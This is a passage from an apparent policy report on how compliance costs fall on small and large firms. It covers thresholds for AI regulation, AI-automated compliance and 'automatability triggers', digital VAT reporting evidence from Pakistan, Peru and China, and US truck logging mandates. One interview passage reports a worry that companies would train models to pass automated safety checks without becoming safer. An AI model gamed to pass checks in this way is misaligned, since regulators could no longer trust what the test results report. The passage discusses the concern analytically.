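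Supporters can reply that the regulated companies reach each level of danger first, so the rules would at least give governments a few months of warning. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for what to do about the other models. They worry that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty, and they favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. This seems to be the most serious weakness in the case for confining the rules, because an exemption that is good for competition may also exempt a dangerous model.

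Duties could also reach exempt firms through contracts. A frontier developer that has to report accidents might make its business customers keep logs, or a bank might ask a start-up for the same safety documents it gets from OpenAI. How often this happens probably depends on the duty. Customers play no part in how a developer vets staff or protects secrets, so those duties would give the developer little to pass on to them. Accident reporting is different because developers often learn of accidents from their customers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest making these reports mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and raise the possibility of separate obligations for companies that modify someone else's model. Neither measure would stop a large customer from demanding more than the law requires.

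Another fear is that lawmakers will lower the threshold later. Even if they don't, a fixed compute threshold can reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, so the cost of a fixed amount of compute falls by about a third annually. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations that costs $100 million today would cost about $30 million in three years, and the law would start to cover companies that lawmakers meant to exempt.

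A threshold set in dollars avoids this, because a company that crosses a $100 million threshold has $100 million to spend, whatever chips cost. But the same money buys a more capable model every year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance on math, science and game benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of training a model to a given level falls even half as fast, a company below the threshold could soon build something as capable as today's frontier models. Lawmakers therefore have to choose whether the threshold should track a company's ability to pay or the danger its models pose, because a dollar threshold tracks danger less closely each year.

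Bommasani and colleagues want thresholds that governments can update easily, including by switching to a different measure. The same flexibility would let a regulator extend the rules to smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer changes, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. They also expect lawmakers without technical training to understand a spending trigger more easily. A statute could let an agency raise the threshold on its own but require a new legislative vote to lower it. This would give start-ups some assurance, but the government would be slower to act if a cheap model turned out to be dangerous.

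## The view that automation makes compliance cheaper and competition fairer

A small developer with a dangerous model is a hard case for lawmakers mainly because compliance is expensive. If the developer could meet a safety duty for a few thousand dollars, a law could cover it without ruining it. Some legal scholars expect AI to bring costs down that far. A related argument is that automated checks help honest small firms by catching the cheats who undercut them. On this third view, automation could shrink the advantage of large firms.

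### How far the cost could fall

In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, expects AI to make most compliance so cheap that lawmakers could treat its cost as zero. He reasons that compliance is mostly simpler legal work, such as reading rules, assessing risks and writing reports. In controlled experiments, AI tools have already helped law students do typical legal tasks faster and, on most tasks, better. Ohm expects cheap consultancies to use AI to serve small businesses that can't afford a compliance department.

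Ohm's main example is the European Union's AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing. Their developers have to document the design, check the training data for bias and write instructions for users. Companies also have to teach their staff about AI. Ohm thinks AI can do at least part of each of these duties, including making training videos for staff, though he expects cybersecurity to need human experts for now.

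Ohm's claim is narrower than it sounds, because he counts only the work of complying, not the changes a law forces on a firm's products or conduct. If a city bans facial recognition, the police have to dismantle their system and investigate crimes some other way, but Ohm doesn't count any of this as a compliance burden. An AI rule could likewise be expensive even if its paperwork costs little.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect more of the cost to remain. O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, worries more about regulating too late, and Frazier, of the University of Texas, about regulating too early. They expect AI to run safety tests on other models, attack those models to find flaws, compile transparency reports, and detect and report incidents. AI could also track new laws and correspond with regulators.

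Automation can't do work that a rule reserves for people, such as a requirement that human testers try to break a model. It also can't guard a data center or shorten a six-month wait before a developer may release a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ohm adds board reviews, public consultations and badly drafted rules to these limits.

Some of the tools these forecasts rely on don't exist yet. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that AI developers will keep up with the rules only by using algorithms that steer a system toward compliance throughout its life, but that researchers have yet to specify how such algorithms should work.

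Reports from other industries suggest that automation saves a lot of time on routine checks. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Will AI-Powered Checks Spell End of Compliance Theater?*, checking a mortgage file used to take two or three hours and now takes 12 minutes, four for the software and eight for a person. This cuts the time by at least 90 percent, but even instant software would leave the eight minutes of human review.

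AI seems to do worse when a regulator looks closely. Wolters Kluwer's *Why "AI-first" compliance programs often fail* (2026) says that AI-first programs at large banks often underperform in regulatory exams and when the bank has to fix problems. The company sells compliance services, so it has a stake in this. Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, cites recent cases at large firms where AI invented facts and argues that AI is a poor fit for auditing. Both are opinion pieces, but if firms with large compliance teams miss such errors, a firm with no compliance staff probably misses more.

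Ohm replies to skeptics that if AI makes too many mistakes to do paperwork, governments have all the more reason to regulate it. That may be right, but small firms would then have to comply with the new rules without the savings from automation.

### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

A start-up that has to comply in 2027 won't be helped by compliance becoming cheap in 2030. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature passes a rule now but the rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Some laws are already conditional on a later event. In *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a podcast interview about the paper, Frazier mentions states that won't create a new occupational license until a study shows a need for it.

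Their sample law would fine anyone who exports certain model weights without permission. It would cover a model trained with more than $10 million of compute if the model makes a person without advanced training 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halves the cost, compared with someone who has only the internet. Human experts do much of this testing today, which a small developer may not be able to afford. The law would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test meets these conditions:

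- It wrongly flags at most 1 percent of the models that the law doesn't cover, and misses at most 1 percent of those it does.
- Every firm subject to the law can buy it on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

The numbers are placeholders. The trigger has an advantage over a spending threshold, which limits only who pays, because it limits how much each covered firm pays. In this example, though, the limit applies only to the cost of finding out whether the law covers a model. A developer whose model is covered would still need permission to export it, and the cost of getting that permission is not capped.

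The Commerce Department could easily check the price, but checking the error rate would be much harder. A test that misses 1 percent of dangerous models would still catch 300 in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So to be 95 percent confident that a test meets the standard, the department would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see no misses. There probably aren't that many, and testing many variants of a few models would be weaker evidence.

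Compliance costs are hard to estimate when they are mostly staff time. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* used three AI models to estimate the first-year work required by a proposed federal reporting rule for AI developers. The official estimate was 333 hours, while the models estimated 280, 380 and 1,140. A rule designed to start once compliance took less than 300 hours could start immediately or years later, depending on which estimate the agency used.

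The authors accept that a trigger could make a rule start too late if AI becomes dangerous before it can automate compliance. O'Keefe says in the interview that triggers make most sense for problems unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the meantime. Their own example, which concerns engineered pathogens, fits this condition badly. O'Keefe also says that society should be willing to spend a lot to prevent another pandemic, so it's odd to wait for a $10,000 test. Someone who wanted to build a model capable of engineering pathogens could also use the automated test to train it.

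A rule that takes effect when a tool becomes available would also give companies that oppose the rule a reason to keep the tool off the market. For example, a 2002 New Jersey law required all handguns sold in the state to be smart guns, which fire only for an authorized user, starting 30 months after smart guns became available anywhere in the country. According to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014), shops in California and Maryland planned to stock one but backed down after many angry calls, and the Maryland owner reported death threats. The law's sponsor conceded that it had held back the technology she meant to encourage. Giffords' *Smart Guns in New Jersey* notes that the law was in effect from 2003 to 2019, but the state never implemented it because no gun on sale met its definition.

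O'Keefe expects AI compliance tools to avoid this problem because an outside company could build one on an open-weight model, and antitrust law would probably stop developers from agreeing not to make one. The outside company would also gain customers as soon as the rule took effect. This argument is good for paperwork tools but weaker for pathogen tests if the best ones need the most capable models, whose owners would be subject to the rule.

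Frazier suggests adding a backstop, so that the rule takes effect after a set period, such as 18 months or three years, even if no tool exists. The European Commission proposed something similar for the AI Act in November 2025. The high-risk duties would have started six or 12 months after the Commission decided that companies had adequate support to comply, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Members of the European Parliament kept the final dates but dropped the trigger to make the rules more predictable, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The regulation that the EU adopted in June 2026 has a fixed date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to CADE's *Council of the EU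 adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. Companies planning budgets would probably also find an automatability trigger too unpredictable.

### Whether small firms get the benefit

Relative to their spending, small firms have the most to gain from cheaper compliance. Frazier estimates that updating a privacy policy costs about $5,000 in outside legal fees, or 9 percent of a typical start-up's monthly spending of $55,000. In the earlier example of a small and a large firm under the same rule, a 90 percent cut in compliance costs would turn the small firm's loss of 11,000 into a profit of 34,900. Its compliance costs as a share of sales would still be about 34 times the large firm's, but both shares would be small.

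That assumes both firms get the same tools and use them equally well. Ohm himself cites reports that Meta plans to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments, so large companies are already planning their own automation rather than waiting for cheap consultancies. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest subsidies for small developers and warn that a few vendors could charge high prices for approved tools.

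Evidence from an older wave of compliance software gives some reason to doubt this view. *Regtech*, a study in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, found that financial firms spent more on technology in response to new internal control requirements and that their profits fell, especially at small firms. Collier's *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too* reports that technology budgets at smaller broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients, rose 30 percent and profits fell 24 percent. The software also reduced customer complaints and misconduct, but large firms got most of those benefits. Because the firms were buying software to meet a new rule, and did so before today's AI existed, the study doesn't show what happens when an existing rule becomes cheaper to follow.

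When the software makes a mistake, the small firm may bear the consequences. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells AI agents that collect evidence and write reports for the security certifications that large buyers often demand. It had more than 1,000 customers by January 2026. Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports an accusation that Delve faked audit reports. Delve denies this and says that customers are responsible for finalizing their own materials. If such contracts generally work this way, a small firm saves money on the work but still bears the risk of errors, which it may lack the staff to spot.

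O'Keefe and Frazier would let lawmakers shift some of this risk. Firms that properly used an approved tool might face fewer inspections, or courts might presume that they had complied unless someone proved otherwise. Firms that gave the tool misleading information would lose the protection.

Such protection makes gaming more attractive. Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed the two, worried that companies would train their models to pass the automated check without making them safer. Frazier replied that firms would have little reason to, because the proposal wouldn't necessarily reward them for a good result. But legal protection would itself be a valuable reward. O'Keefe was more willing to concede the problem and thought AI might also help regulators write measures that are harder to game.

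Cheaper compliance could also lead lawmakers to require more of it. In the interview, Frazier says that if compliance is nearly costless, there is little reason not to regulate everyone. But a start-up that is exempt today would be worse off if lawmakers replaced its exemption with even a cheap duty. Firms that are already covered could lose their savings too, since a 90 percent fall in the cost of each duty would be cancelled out if the number of duties grew tenfold.

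A Hamburg court has already expanded a legal duty because of what AI can do. LAION, a nonprofit, had compiled links to billions of images that companies use to train AI. German copyright law allows such data mining for many purposes unless the owner objects in "machine readable" form, which many people took to mean a standard file on the website. The court decided that objections in ordinary terms of service could also count, because AI can now read them. Anyone collecting data would then have to check each site's legal terms, which costs little with AI but would otherwise be close to impossible. Ohm welcomes the ruling's logic but warns that automation could encourage laws too complex for people to understand. A small firm under such laws would depend on its software vendor even to know what they required.

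### Catching the cheats who undercut honest firms

Automation can make competition fairer even if compliance still costs money. Suppose a shop has to charge 100 for an item to cover its costs and earn a normal profit, and sales tax adds 15. An honest shop charges 115, while a cheat can charge 105 and keep the extra 5. If automated checks add 1 to the honest shop's costs but force the cheat to pay the tax, the honest shop comes out well ahead. If the cheat evades the checks, for instance by taking unrecorded cash, the honest shop pays for them and is still undercut. The argument therefore depends on how many cheats the checks catch, which tax records can help show.

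Many of the cheats are probably small firms too. Some may survive only because they don't pay tax, so effective enforcement could help honest small firms while reducing the total number of small firms.

Automated checks can also protect small firms from a large one. Amazon runs a marketplace and, in most countries, sells its own goods there, competing with independent sellers. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) examines how Amazon chooses the default seller for a product, lists competing offers, picks products for its voice assistant and recommends related items. Inspectors can't follow billions of transactions by hand, but a program can query the site repeatedly or pose as a shopper, and the independent sellers don't have to file anything.

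Interpreting the results is harder. If the site favors Amazon's products, that may be because shoppers prefer them, and there may be no neutral version of the page to compare it with. Dash and colleagues don't try to determine whether Amazon broke the law.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of all three views could agree that a $2 million duty would hurt a start-up with $10 million in sales, but they disagree on the questions below.

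| Question | Compliance costs entrench large firms | Rules can spare firms that can't pay | Automation makes compliance cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the costs mostly fixed and regressive? | Yes, and each new government's rules add more | Often, so laws need exemptions | Now, yes, but AI can remove much of the cost |
| Do small firms leave or never enter? | Yes, because investors fund fewer of them | Rarely at the frontier, where chips cost far more than compliance | Some cheats may leave, while honest firms gain customers |
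| Are AI duties large relative to an entrant's budget? | Yes, for a start-up with little revenue | No, for a company training frontier models | Not once AI runs the tests and writes the reports |
| Do exemptions hold? | Often not, because lawmakers choose the wrong measure | Yes, if the threshold is high and hard to lower | They matter less if every firm can comply cheaply |
| Do incumbents seek the rules? | Yes, to keep rivals out | Their support may only mean that they already do the work | They have less to gain if rivals can automate too |

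## What digital tax reporting costs small and large firms

Value-added tax (VAT) provides the most direct evidence on whether automated checks cost small firms more. A firm charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases, and sends the difference to the government. In the 1990s almost every country with the tax asked firms for little more than the totals, on a one-page form that the International Monetary Fund recommended. More than 40 countries now require firms to report individual transactions, according to Waseem, who reviews the extra tax this brings in and what it costs firms.

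### Four reporting tools and what matching can catch

Tax authorities collect transaction data with four main tools:

- E-invoicing requires a firm to issue its invoices in a standard electronic format through a platform that the government chooses, so the authority can match each sale with the buyer's record in real time.
- E-reporting requires a firm to submit details of every sale and purchase when it files its VAT return.
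- Electronic fiscal devices are cash registers and similar machines that record sales and send them to the authority. Governments mostly require them in shops, restaurants and hotels.
- A standard audit file is an extract from a firm's accounting system, in a common format, that the firm submits from time to time to make audits easier.

Matching catches a firm that leaves out a sale its trading partner reports, but not two firms that agree on a false invoice. It also can't catch missing-trader fraud, in which a supplier collects VAT from its customers and disappears without paying it to the government, because the supplier's invoices match what the buyers reported. Transaction data may help auditors decide where to look for these schemes, but an official still has to do the audit.

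Some firms tamper with the data before it reaches the authority, for instance by using "zappers" to erase sales from a cash register. Tax offices in Shenzhen and Beijing are testing invoice platforms built on blockchain, a ledger that is hard to alter. This protects a record after someone enters it but can't correct a false entry. Cash sales to shoppers are also hard to check, because shoppers don't file VAT returns and the authority usually has nothing to compare with the shop's record.

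### The survey of Pakistani firms

Pakistan introduced e-reporting in 2008, and firms there submit details of all their sales and purchases every month. For *At What Cost?*, Muhammad Ahmed, Mohamed Badran, Nasreen Nawaz and Mazhar Waseem surveyed many Pakistani firms to estimate the total cost of preparing and filing VAT returns, and how much of that cost e-reporting had added. They sorted the firms into ten groups by turnover and calculated each group's cost as a share of the VAT it sent to the government.

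The smallest firms spent more on compliance than they paid in VAT. Medium-sized firms spent the equivalent of 40 to 80 percent of their VAT payments, and the largest spent less than 20 percent, or around 15 percent in Waseem's summary. E-reporting accounted for more than three quarters of the cost.

Firms may exaggerate their costs in a survey, but this would explain the gap only if small firms exaggerated several times as much as large ones. The split between e-reporting and other costs is less certain, because Pakistani firms have had to use e-reporting since 2008 and many have probably never filed a VAT return without it.

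A bigger problem is that the VAT a firm remits can be very small. A firm that buys goods for 95 and sells them for 100 owes VAT only on the difference of 5. The table shows how much this matters, using a hypothetical 18 percent tax rate and the Pakistani cost shares.

| | Large firm | Small firm, same margin | Small firm, thin margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Purchases | 80 | 80 | 95 |
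| VAT remitted | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Compliance cost as share of VAT remitted | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Compliance cost as share of sales | 0.54% | 3.6% | 0.9% |

As a share of sales, the small firm's cost is nearly seven times the large firm's if they have the same margin, but less than twice the large firm's if the small firm's margin is thin. A firm that hides some of its sales also pays less VAT, which makes its compliance costs look higher relative to the VAT it pays. Some firms owe no VAT in a given period. Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2022), in *Digitalization to improve tax compliance*, found that Peruvian firms had no taxable value added in about 17 percent of quarterly records.

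World Bank surveys in developing countries report compliance costs as a share of turnover, which is a better measure. This share also falls sharply as firms get larger. But the surveys cover the cost of complying with all taxes, so they don't show how much digital reporting adds.

Waseem reports European Commission estimates for 20 member states in which compliance with VAT and other indirect taxes costs the smallest firms 50 to 60 percent of revenue and large firms 25 to 30 percent. For smaller firms in Italy and Czechia, the figure exceeds 100 percent. "Revenue" here almost certainly means tax paid, not sales. Otherwise these Italian and Czech firms would be spending more on compliance than they earned from customers, and Waseem's policy brief describes the same costs as exceeding the firms' entire VAT liability. The evidence that the burden is regressive is therefore strong, but its size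 relative to sales remains unclear.

E-reporting may also cost firms more than other tools. It requires a separate submission, so it saves them less than e-invoicing does. In Peru, e-invoices replaced paper ones that firms had to print, post and store. Bellon and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch cut the cost of an invoice from $0.56 to $0.20 for small and medium-sized firms, and to even less for the smallest. If that estimate leaves out the cost of the new system, a firm paying $1,000 a year for one would need to send about 2,800 invoices a year to break even.

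### How much more tax governments collect

Governments accept these costs because they expect to collect more tax. The results below come from Waseem's review, except the Peruvian one, which comes from Bellon and colleagues.

| Country | Tool | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Electronic sales registers | VAT revenue up 48% |
| Pakistan | E-reporting | VAT remitted up nearly 30% |
| Peru | E-invoicing | Reported sales up 7.4% over the first year |
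| Rwanda | E-invoicing | Modest alone, but about $32,000 more VAT per firm when combined with audits |
| Rwanda | Fiscal devices | VAT revenue up 5.4% |
| Tanzania | Surprise inspections to enforce use of fiscal devices | Reported daily sales up about 2% |
| Kenya | Fiscal devices | No sustained increase |

Tax reporting devices seem to achieve little when nobody follows up on the data. Many Kenyan businesses avoided using them. In Rwanda more than 75 percent of VAT payers had a device within months, but many sellers still didn't issue receipts, and the revenue authority called the effect on tax "disappointing". A field experiment in Tanzania found that surprise inspections raised reported sales, mostly at larger firms, while an information campaign without inspections had no effect. Too much data can also be a problem, because officials can spend their time sorting out honest mistakes when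 the records of buyers and sellers disagree as often as they did in Uganda.

Senegal required its large taxpayers to file and pay electronically from July 2017, and about 80 percent had registered by January 2018. Czajka, Diouf and Santoro (2026), in *Do Electronic Filing and Payment Increase Tax Compliance?*, found no clear short-run gain in compliance, but the better records showed that paper filing had understated formal employment by at least 20 percent.

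Bellon and colleagues ran one of the best-designed studies, in Peru. The government introduced e-invoicing in waves, starting with large firms, so they could compare firms that already had to use it with similar firms that did not yet have to. Their sample covers about 53,000 firms, which paid 85 percent of domestic VAT. Four quarters after the requirement began, reported sales were 15 percent higher and reported purchases 11 percent higher. Waseem writes in a policy brief that gains of 10 to 15 percent arrived "by year four", but Bellon and colleagues date them to the fourth quarter, as Waseem does in his longer paper. The date matters for judging costs because a gain that takes one year to arrive does more to justify a costly system than one that takes four.

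Higher reported sales did not immediately bring in much more money. The tax that Peruvian firms owed rose 8.2 percent in the first year. Their payments rose 5.4 percent on average, but this increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Many firms used VAT credits from earlier years to reduce their payments. By a rough calculation for small and large firms together, tax obligations rose 6.7 percent while payments fell 3.1 percent. Credits run out eventually, so the government may have collected more later. By the fourth quarter, payments by firms in the sample were already 13 percent higher.

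### Whether the extra revenue is worth the cost

When a firm pays more tax, the government gains what the firm loses, so extra revenue is not a gain of the same size for society. Waseem uses a formula from the economists Michael Keen and Joel Slemrod:

**net gain = (m − 1) × extra revenue − m × extra administrative cost − extra compliance cost**

Here m is the value to society of one more unit of public money. If m is 1.5 and a firm pays 100 more in VAT, the firm loses 100 and the revenue is worth 150 to society, for a net gain of 50. The formula also multiplies the administrative cost by m, because that cost comes out of public money.

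Waseem assumes that revenue rises by 24 percent, the middle of the range of estimates. At m = 1.5, this is worth 12 percent of the original VAT. Administration costs about 1 percent of the extra revenue, which reduces the gain by 0.36 points to 11.64 percent. Society gains overall only if e-reporting costs firms less than that.

Waseem's policy brief describes the result as positive for the largest 20 percent of firms, whose compliance cost it puts below 20 percent of VAT. A cost below 20 percent doesn't guarantee a positive result. If e-reporting accounts for three quarters of the total cost, it adds 15 percent when the total is 20 percent, which is more than 11.64. When the total is 15 percent, it adds 11.25, and the result is barely positive.

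Even that is probably too favorable, because the two percentages use different bases. The revenue gain is a share of the VAT firms paid before e-reporting, while the survey expressed costs as a share of the VAT they pay with it. If VAT has risen by 24 percent, a cost of 15 percent of today's VAT equals 18.6 percent of the old amount. The table makes this correction and assumes that e-reporting accounts for three quarters of compliance costs for firms of every size, which reduces the 18.6 percent to 13.95 percent. The last three columns are percentages of the VAT paid before the reform.

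| Total compliance cost (% of VAT remitted now) | Cost of e-reporting | Net gain if m = 1.5 | Net gain if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 2.3 | 14.2 |
| 15 | 14.0 | −2.3 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 18.6 | −7.0 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 37.2 | −25.6 | −13.7 |
| 100 | 93.0 | −81.4 | −69.5 |

At m = 1.5, the reform is worthwhile only if a firm's total compliance cost is below about 12.5 percent of its VAT. The largest Pakistani firms, at around 15 percent, are slightly above that limit. At m = 2 they are well within it, so the result depends heavily on m. Waseem's value of 1.5 comes from a study of spending on school buildings in California, and a poor country that lacks basic clinics and roads might well get more out of each unit of public money.

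The smallest firms do badly in both columns, and at m = 1.5 no rise in revenue could make up for this. If a firm's compliance cost equals its VAT, e-reporting alone costs the firm three quarters of the tax it pays. Even if all of that tax were new revenue, the gain to society would be only half that tax.

The calculation credits each firm only with the extra tax it pays itself. But a small shop's list of purchases may also expose a supplier that hid its sales, and the extra VAT then shows up in the supplier's payments. Small firms' reports would then be worth more than the table shows. The calculation also assumes that revenue rises by 24 percent at firms of every size. In Peru, the tax owed by small and medium-sized firms rose 11.6 percent, while the rise at large firms was smaller and statistically insignificant. If large firms were already mostly honest, even a low compliance cost could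 exceed the revenue from their reports.

### Honest firms, cheats and firms that leave

The formula also leaves out competition. It counts the tax that a cheating shop starts paying but not the gain to its honest rivals. The Peruvian results suggest that there was plenty of cheating for e-invoicing to reduce, since the effects were larger in construction and business services, where compliance has traditionally been poor. The tax authority didn't significantly change its audit strategy in those years, so Bellon and colleagues think firms reported more because they were more afraid of getting caught.

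Honest small firms probably gain only modestly, on average, when their rivals have to pay more VAT. If VAT is 3.6 percent of sales, as for the firms in the earlier table with a 20 percent margin, an 11.6 percent rise in a rival's VAT adds about 0.4 percent of sales to the rival's costs. A 30 percent rise, as in Pakistan, would add about 1 percent. At the same margin, the smallest Pakistani firms would spend about 2.7 percent of sales on e-reporting, so most of them would lose more from paperwork than they gained from fairer competition. But if a few serious cheats account for most of the increase, the honest firms competing with them could gain far more than they spend.

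China's Golden Tax Project shows that large firms cheat too. In a pilot that began in 1994, typists in 50 cities entered invoices into a database by hand. They made many errors, and firms could still fake purchases from suppliers in other cities. The second phase, which began in 2001, linked the whole country and gave each computer-generated invoice an encrypted code, so the database would have no record of an entirely invented invoice. The government phased out handwritten invoices for the largest transactions first, and for all transactions by January 2003. The share of invoices that the authorities suspected of fraud fell from 0.22 to 0.02 percent during 2001.

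The second phase covered the whole country, so there was no untouched group of firms for comparison. In *Technological Adoption and Taxation*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared industries by how much of their costs, such as wages, firms can't deduct from VAT. Firms with few legitimate deductions have more reason to claim false ones. After 2001, VAT payments rose more in industries with few legitimate deductions, because firms there claimed fewer deductions while their reported sales barely changed. Fan and colleagues attribute about 13.7 percent of the growth in China's VAT revenue between 1998 and 2007 to the reform.

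The data cover manufacturers with yearly revenue above 5 million yuan, then about $600,000, so the result offers little evidence about the smallest firms. It suggests that automated checks can take an unfair advantage away from sizable firms. It is harder to tell from tax payments how many customers their honest rivals gained as a result.

Bellon and colleagues found that more Peruvian firms exited between the announcement of the e-invoicing requirement and its deadline, especially in industries with poor tax compliance. They suggest that some firms preferred to exit rather than pay their taxes or risk detection, and that others found the new system too expensive. The concentration of exits in industries where evasion was common fits the first explanation better, but firms there may also have had weaker accounting systems.

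In tax records, a firm that closes looks the same as one that keeps trading without reporting its sales, so some of the recorded exits may be firms that moved into the informal economy. The main Peruvian estimates leave out firms that entered or exited during the study, so they don't count the tax the government lost when firms left. They also leave out the smallest firms, since the data start at about $175,000 in yearly sales.

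Peru's e-invoicing requirement affected even exempt firms. In *Digitalization and Tax Compliance Spillovers*, Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2022) found that firms were less likely to keep trading with a partner that had to adopt e-invoicing, and that this effect only partly reversed when both adopted it. Smaller firms whose partners came under the requirement also reported 11 percent more sales and paid 17 percent more VAT that year. These results suggest that the requirement made exempt firms report more honestly, but also that some of them lost a customer or supplier. Since the first waves covered mostly large firms, an exempt small supplier might lose a large customer that wants all its invoices in the new format.

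Evidence that digital reporting pushes firms into the informal economy is mostly indirect. Waseem (2018), in *Taxes, informality and income shifting*, studied a reform that raised taxes on Pakistani partnerships much more than on other kinds of business. Partnerships reported lower earnings, moved into informality or changed their legal form. The cause was a higher tax rate, but reporting costs might have a similar effect, and Waseem lists the long-run effects on formalization, entry and exit among the questions governments should study.

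### Ways to spare small firms

High thresholds look like the cheapest remedy. The largest 20 percent of firms typically pay more than 80 percent of VAT. If digital reporting raised every firm's VAT by the same percentage, exempting the other 80 percent of firms would give up less than a fifth of the extra revenue. The loss would probably be larger, since smaller firms responded more in Peru. Pakistan's experience suggests that adding small taxpayers brings in little by itself. According to the newspaper Dawn, an Asian Development Bank guide says that widening the country's tax base without better compliance from existing taxpayers produced minimal revenue and higher administrative costs.

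Waseem recommends starting with the firms that together pay 70 to 80 percent of tax revenue and lowering the threshold over three to five years. Governments tend to lower it. India introduced e-invoicing in October 2020 for firms with yearly turnover above 5 billion rupees and had cut the threshold to 50 million by August 2023. Italy's requirement has covered firms with turnover as low as €25,000 since January 2024. Lowering the threshold gradually gives small firms time, but it saves them money in the long run only if compliance gets cheaper before the requirement reaches them.

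To reduce the recurring cost, Waseem suggests letting small firms report quarterly totals instead of every transaction. This would remove the work that accounts for most of the cost in Pakistan, but the tax authority would have less data to match. It could still add up what larger customers say they bought from a small firm and check that the firm's reported sales are at least as high. This check wouldn't work for a shop that sells mainly to consumers.

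Free software lowers the fixed cost, but firms still have to enter their data. Peru's tax authority offered a free program and a free online portal for firms that issue few invoices. These tools probably help a firm with good digital records much more than one whose owner spends evenings typing in transactions by hand, as in the IGC's example.

Grace periods mainly help firms set up and do not reduce costs that recur every month. Waseem suggests 12 to 18 months without penalties, along with help desks and training. In Peru, only 40 to 60 percent of firms had adopted e-invoicing by their original deadlines, even though many of them were large. The tax authority extended the deadlines by about a year on average, and most firms had adopted e-invoicing by the final deadlines.

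Authorities can also use the data to save firms work, for instance by filling in their VAT returns, but this depends on accurate records. If the authority filled in returns from data like Uganda's, a small firm would have to find and correct the errors itself. Waseem therefore advises governments to set up unique identification numbers for taxpayers and invoices, and clear procedures for correcting mistakes, before requiring anyone to report individual transactions.

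## Electronic monitoring of truckers, hospital audits and copyright filters

Digital tax reporting is hard on small firms mainly because someone has to prepare and send the data every month. Other automated checks impose different costs. American truckers have to put a recording device in each truck, hospitals have to answer auditors who use software to flag suspicious bills, and online platforms in the European Union have to screen what their users upload.

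### Electronic logs for truckers

Federal rules limit most truck drivers hauling freight to 11 hours of driving, all within 14 hours of starting the day. For decades drivers wrote their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since December 18, 2017, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) has required nearly all trucking firms to use electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and record when the truck moves. Inspectors began enforcing the rule strictly in April 2018. Trucks with engines from before 2000 are exempt.

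Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them.

The devices themselves are not very regressive. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) put the cost at $165 to $832 per truck per year, with a popular model at $495. A driver who owns one truck and takes in $200,000 a year would pay about 0.25 percent of sales for that model. A fleet of 1,000 trucks with the same sales per truck would pay the same share, or somewhat less with a bulk discount. The fixed burden is mostly the time it takes to choose a device and learn to use it.

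Having to obey the limit on hours probably costs small carriers more than the device does. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, a 2019 MH&L News article by the researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, explains why. A large carrier can leave spare trailers at a customer's warehouse, so its driver can drop off one trailer, hook up another and leave. A small carrier usually can't afford spare trailers, so its driver has to wait while workers load the truck. Waiting uses up the 14 hours, and a driver with a paper log could hide it. Ohm's forecast that compliance will be nearly free leaves out costs like this one.

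Dills (2017), in *ELDs’ capacity squeeze assumption no. 2*, describes a small fleet that switched to electronic logs and doubled its delay charge for regular customers, from $50 to $100 an hour after two free hours. But its owner said that customers answered requests for higher freight rates with "a polite 'no'".

### What small carriers did under the mandate

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compares smaller carriers before and after the mandate with eight large carriers that already had the devices. It uses data from about four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. A University of Arkansas summary reports that after the mandate, single-truck carriers had 43 percent fewer violations of the limits on hours but 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding,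 following too closely and changing lanes too often. Crashes at small carriers did not fall and may have increased.

The researchers think drivers hurried to fit the same work into fewer hours, since most earn more when they cover more miles. Balthrop points out that a driver can now see on the dashboard that 20 minutes are left.

The crash results are less certain than the others. Lockridge (2022) reports in *ELD Mandate* that crashes rose 11.6 percent for carriers with one truck and 9 percent for those with two to 20. These appear to be raw changes in the number of crashes, so they also reflect any increase in traffic. Freight was booming in 2018, and small carriers probably had more reason than large ones to drive extra miles, because more of them charge the current market price for each load. After adjusting for total freight spending and the number of registered carriers, Scott and his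 colleagues found no improvement at small carriers relative to large ones, but neither adjustment would fully capture a boom that benefited small carriers more.

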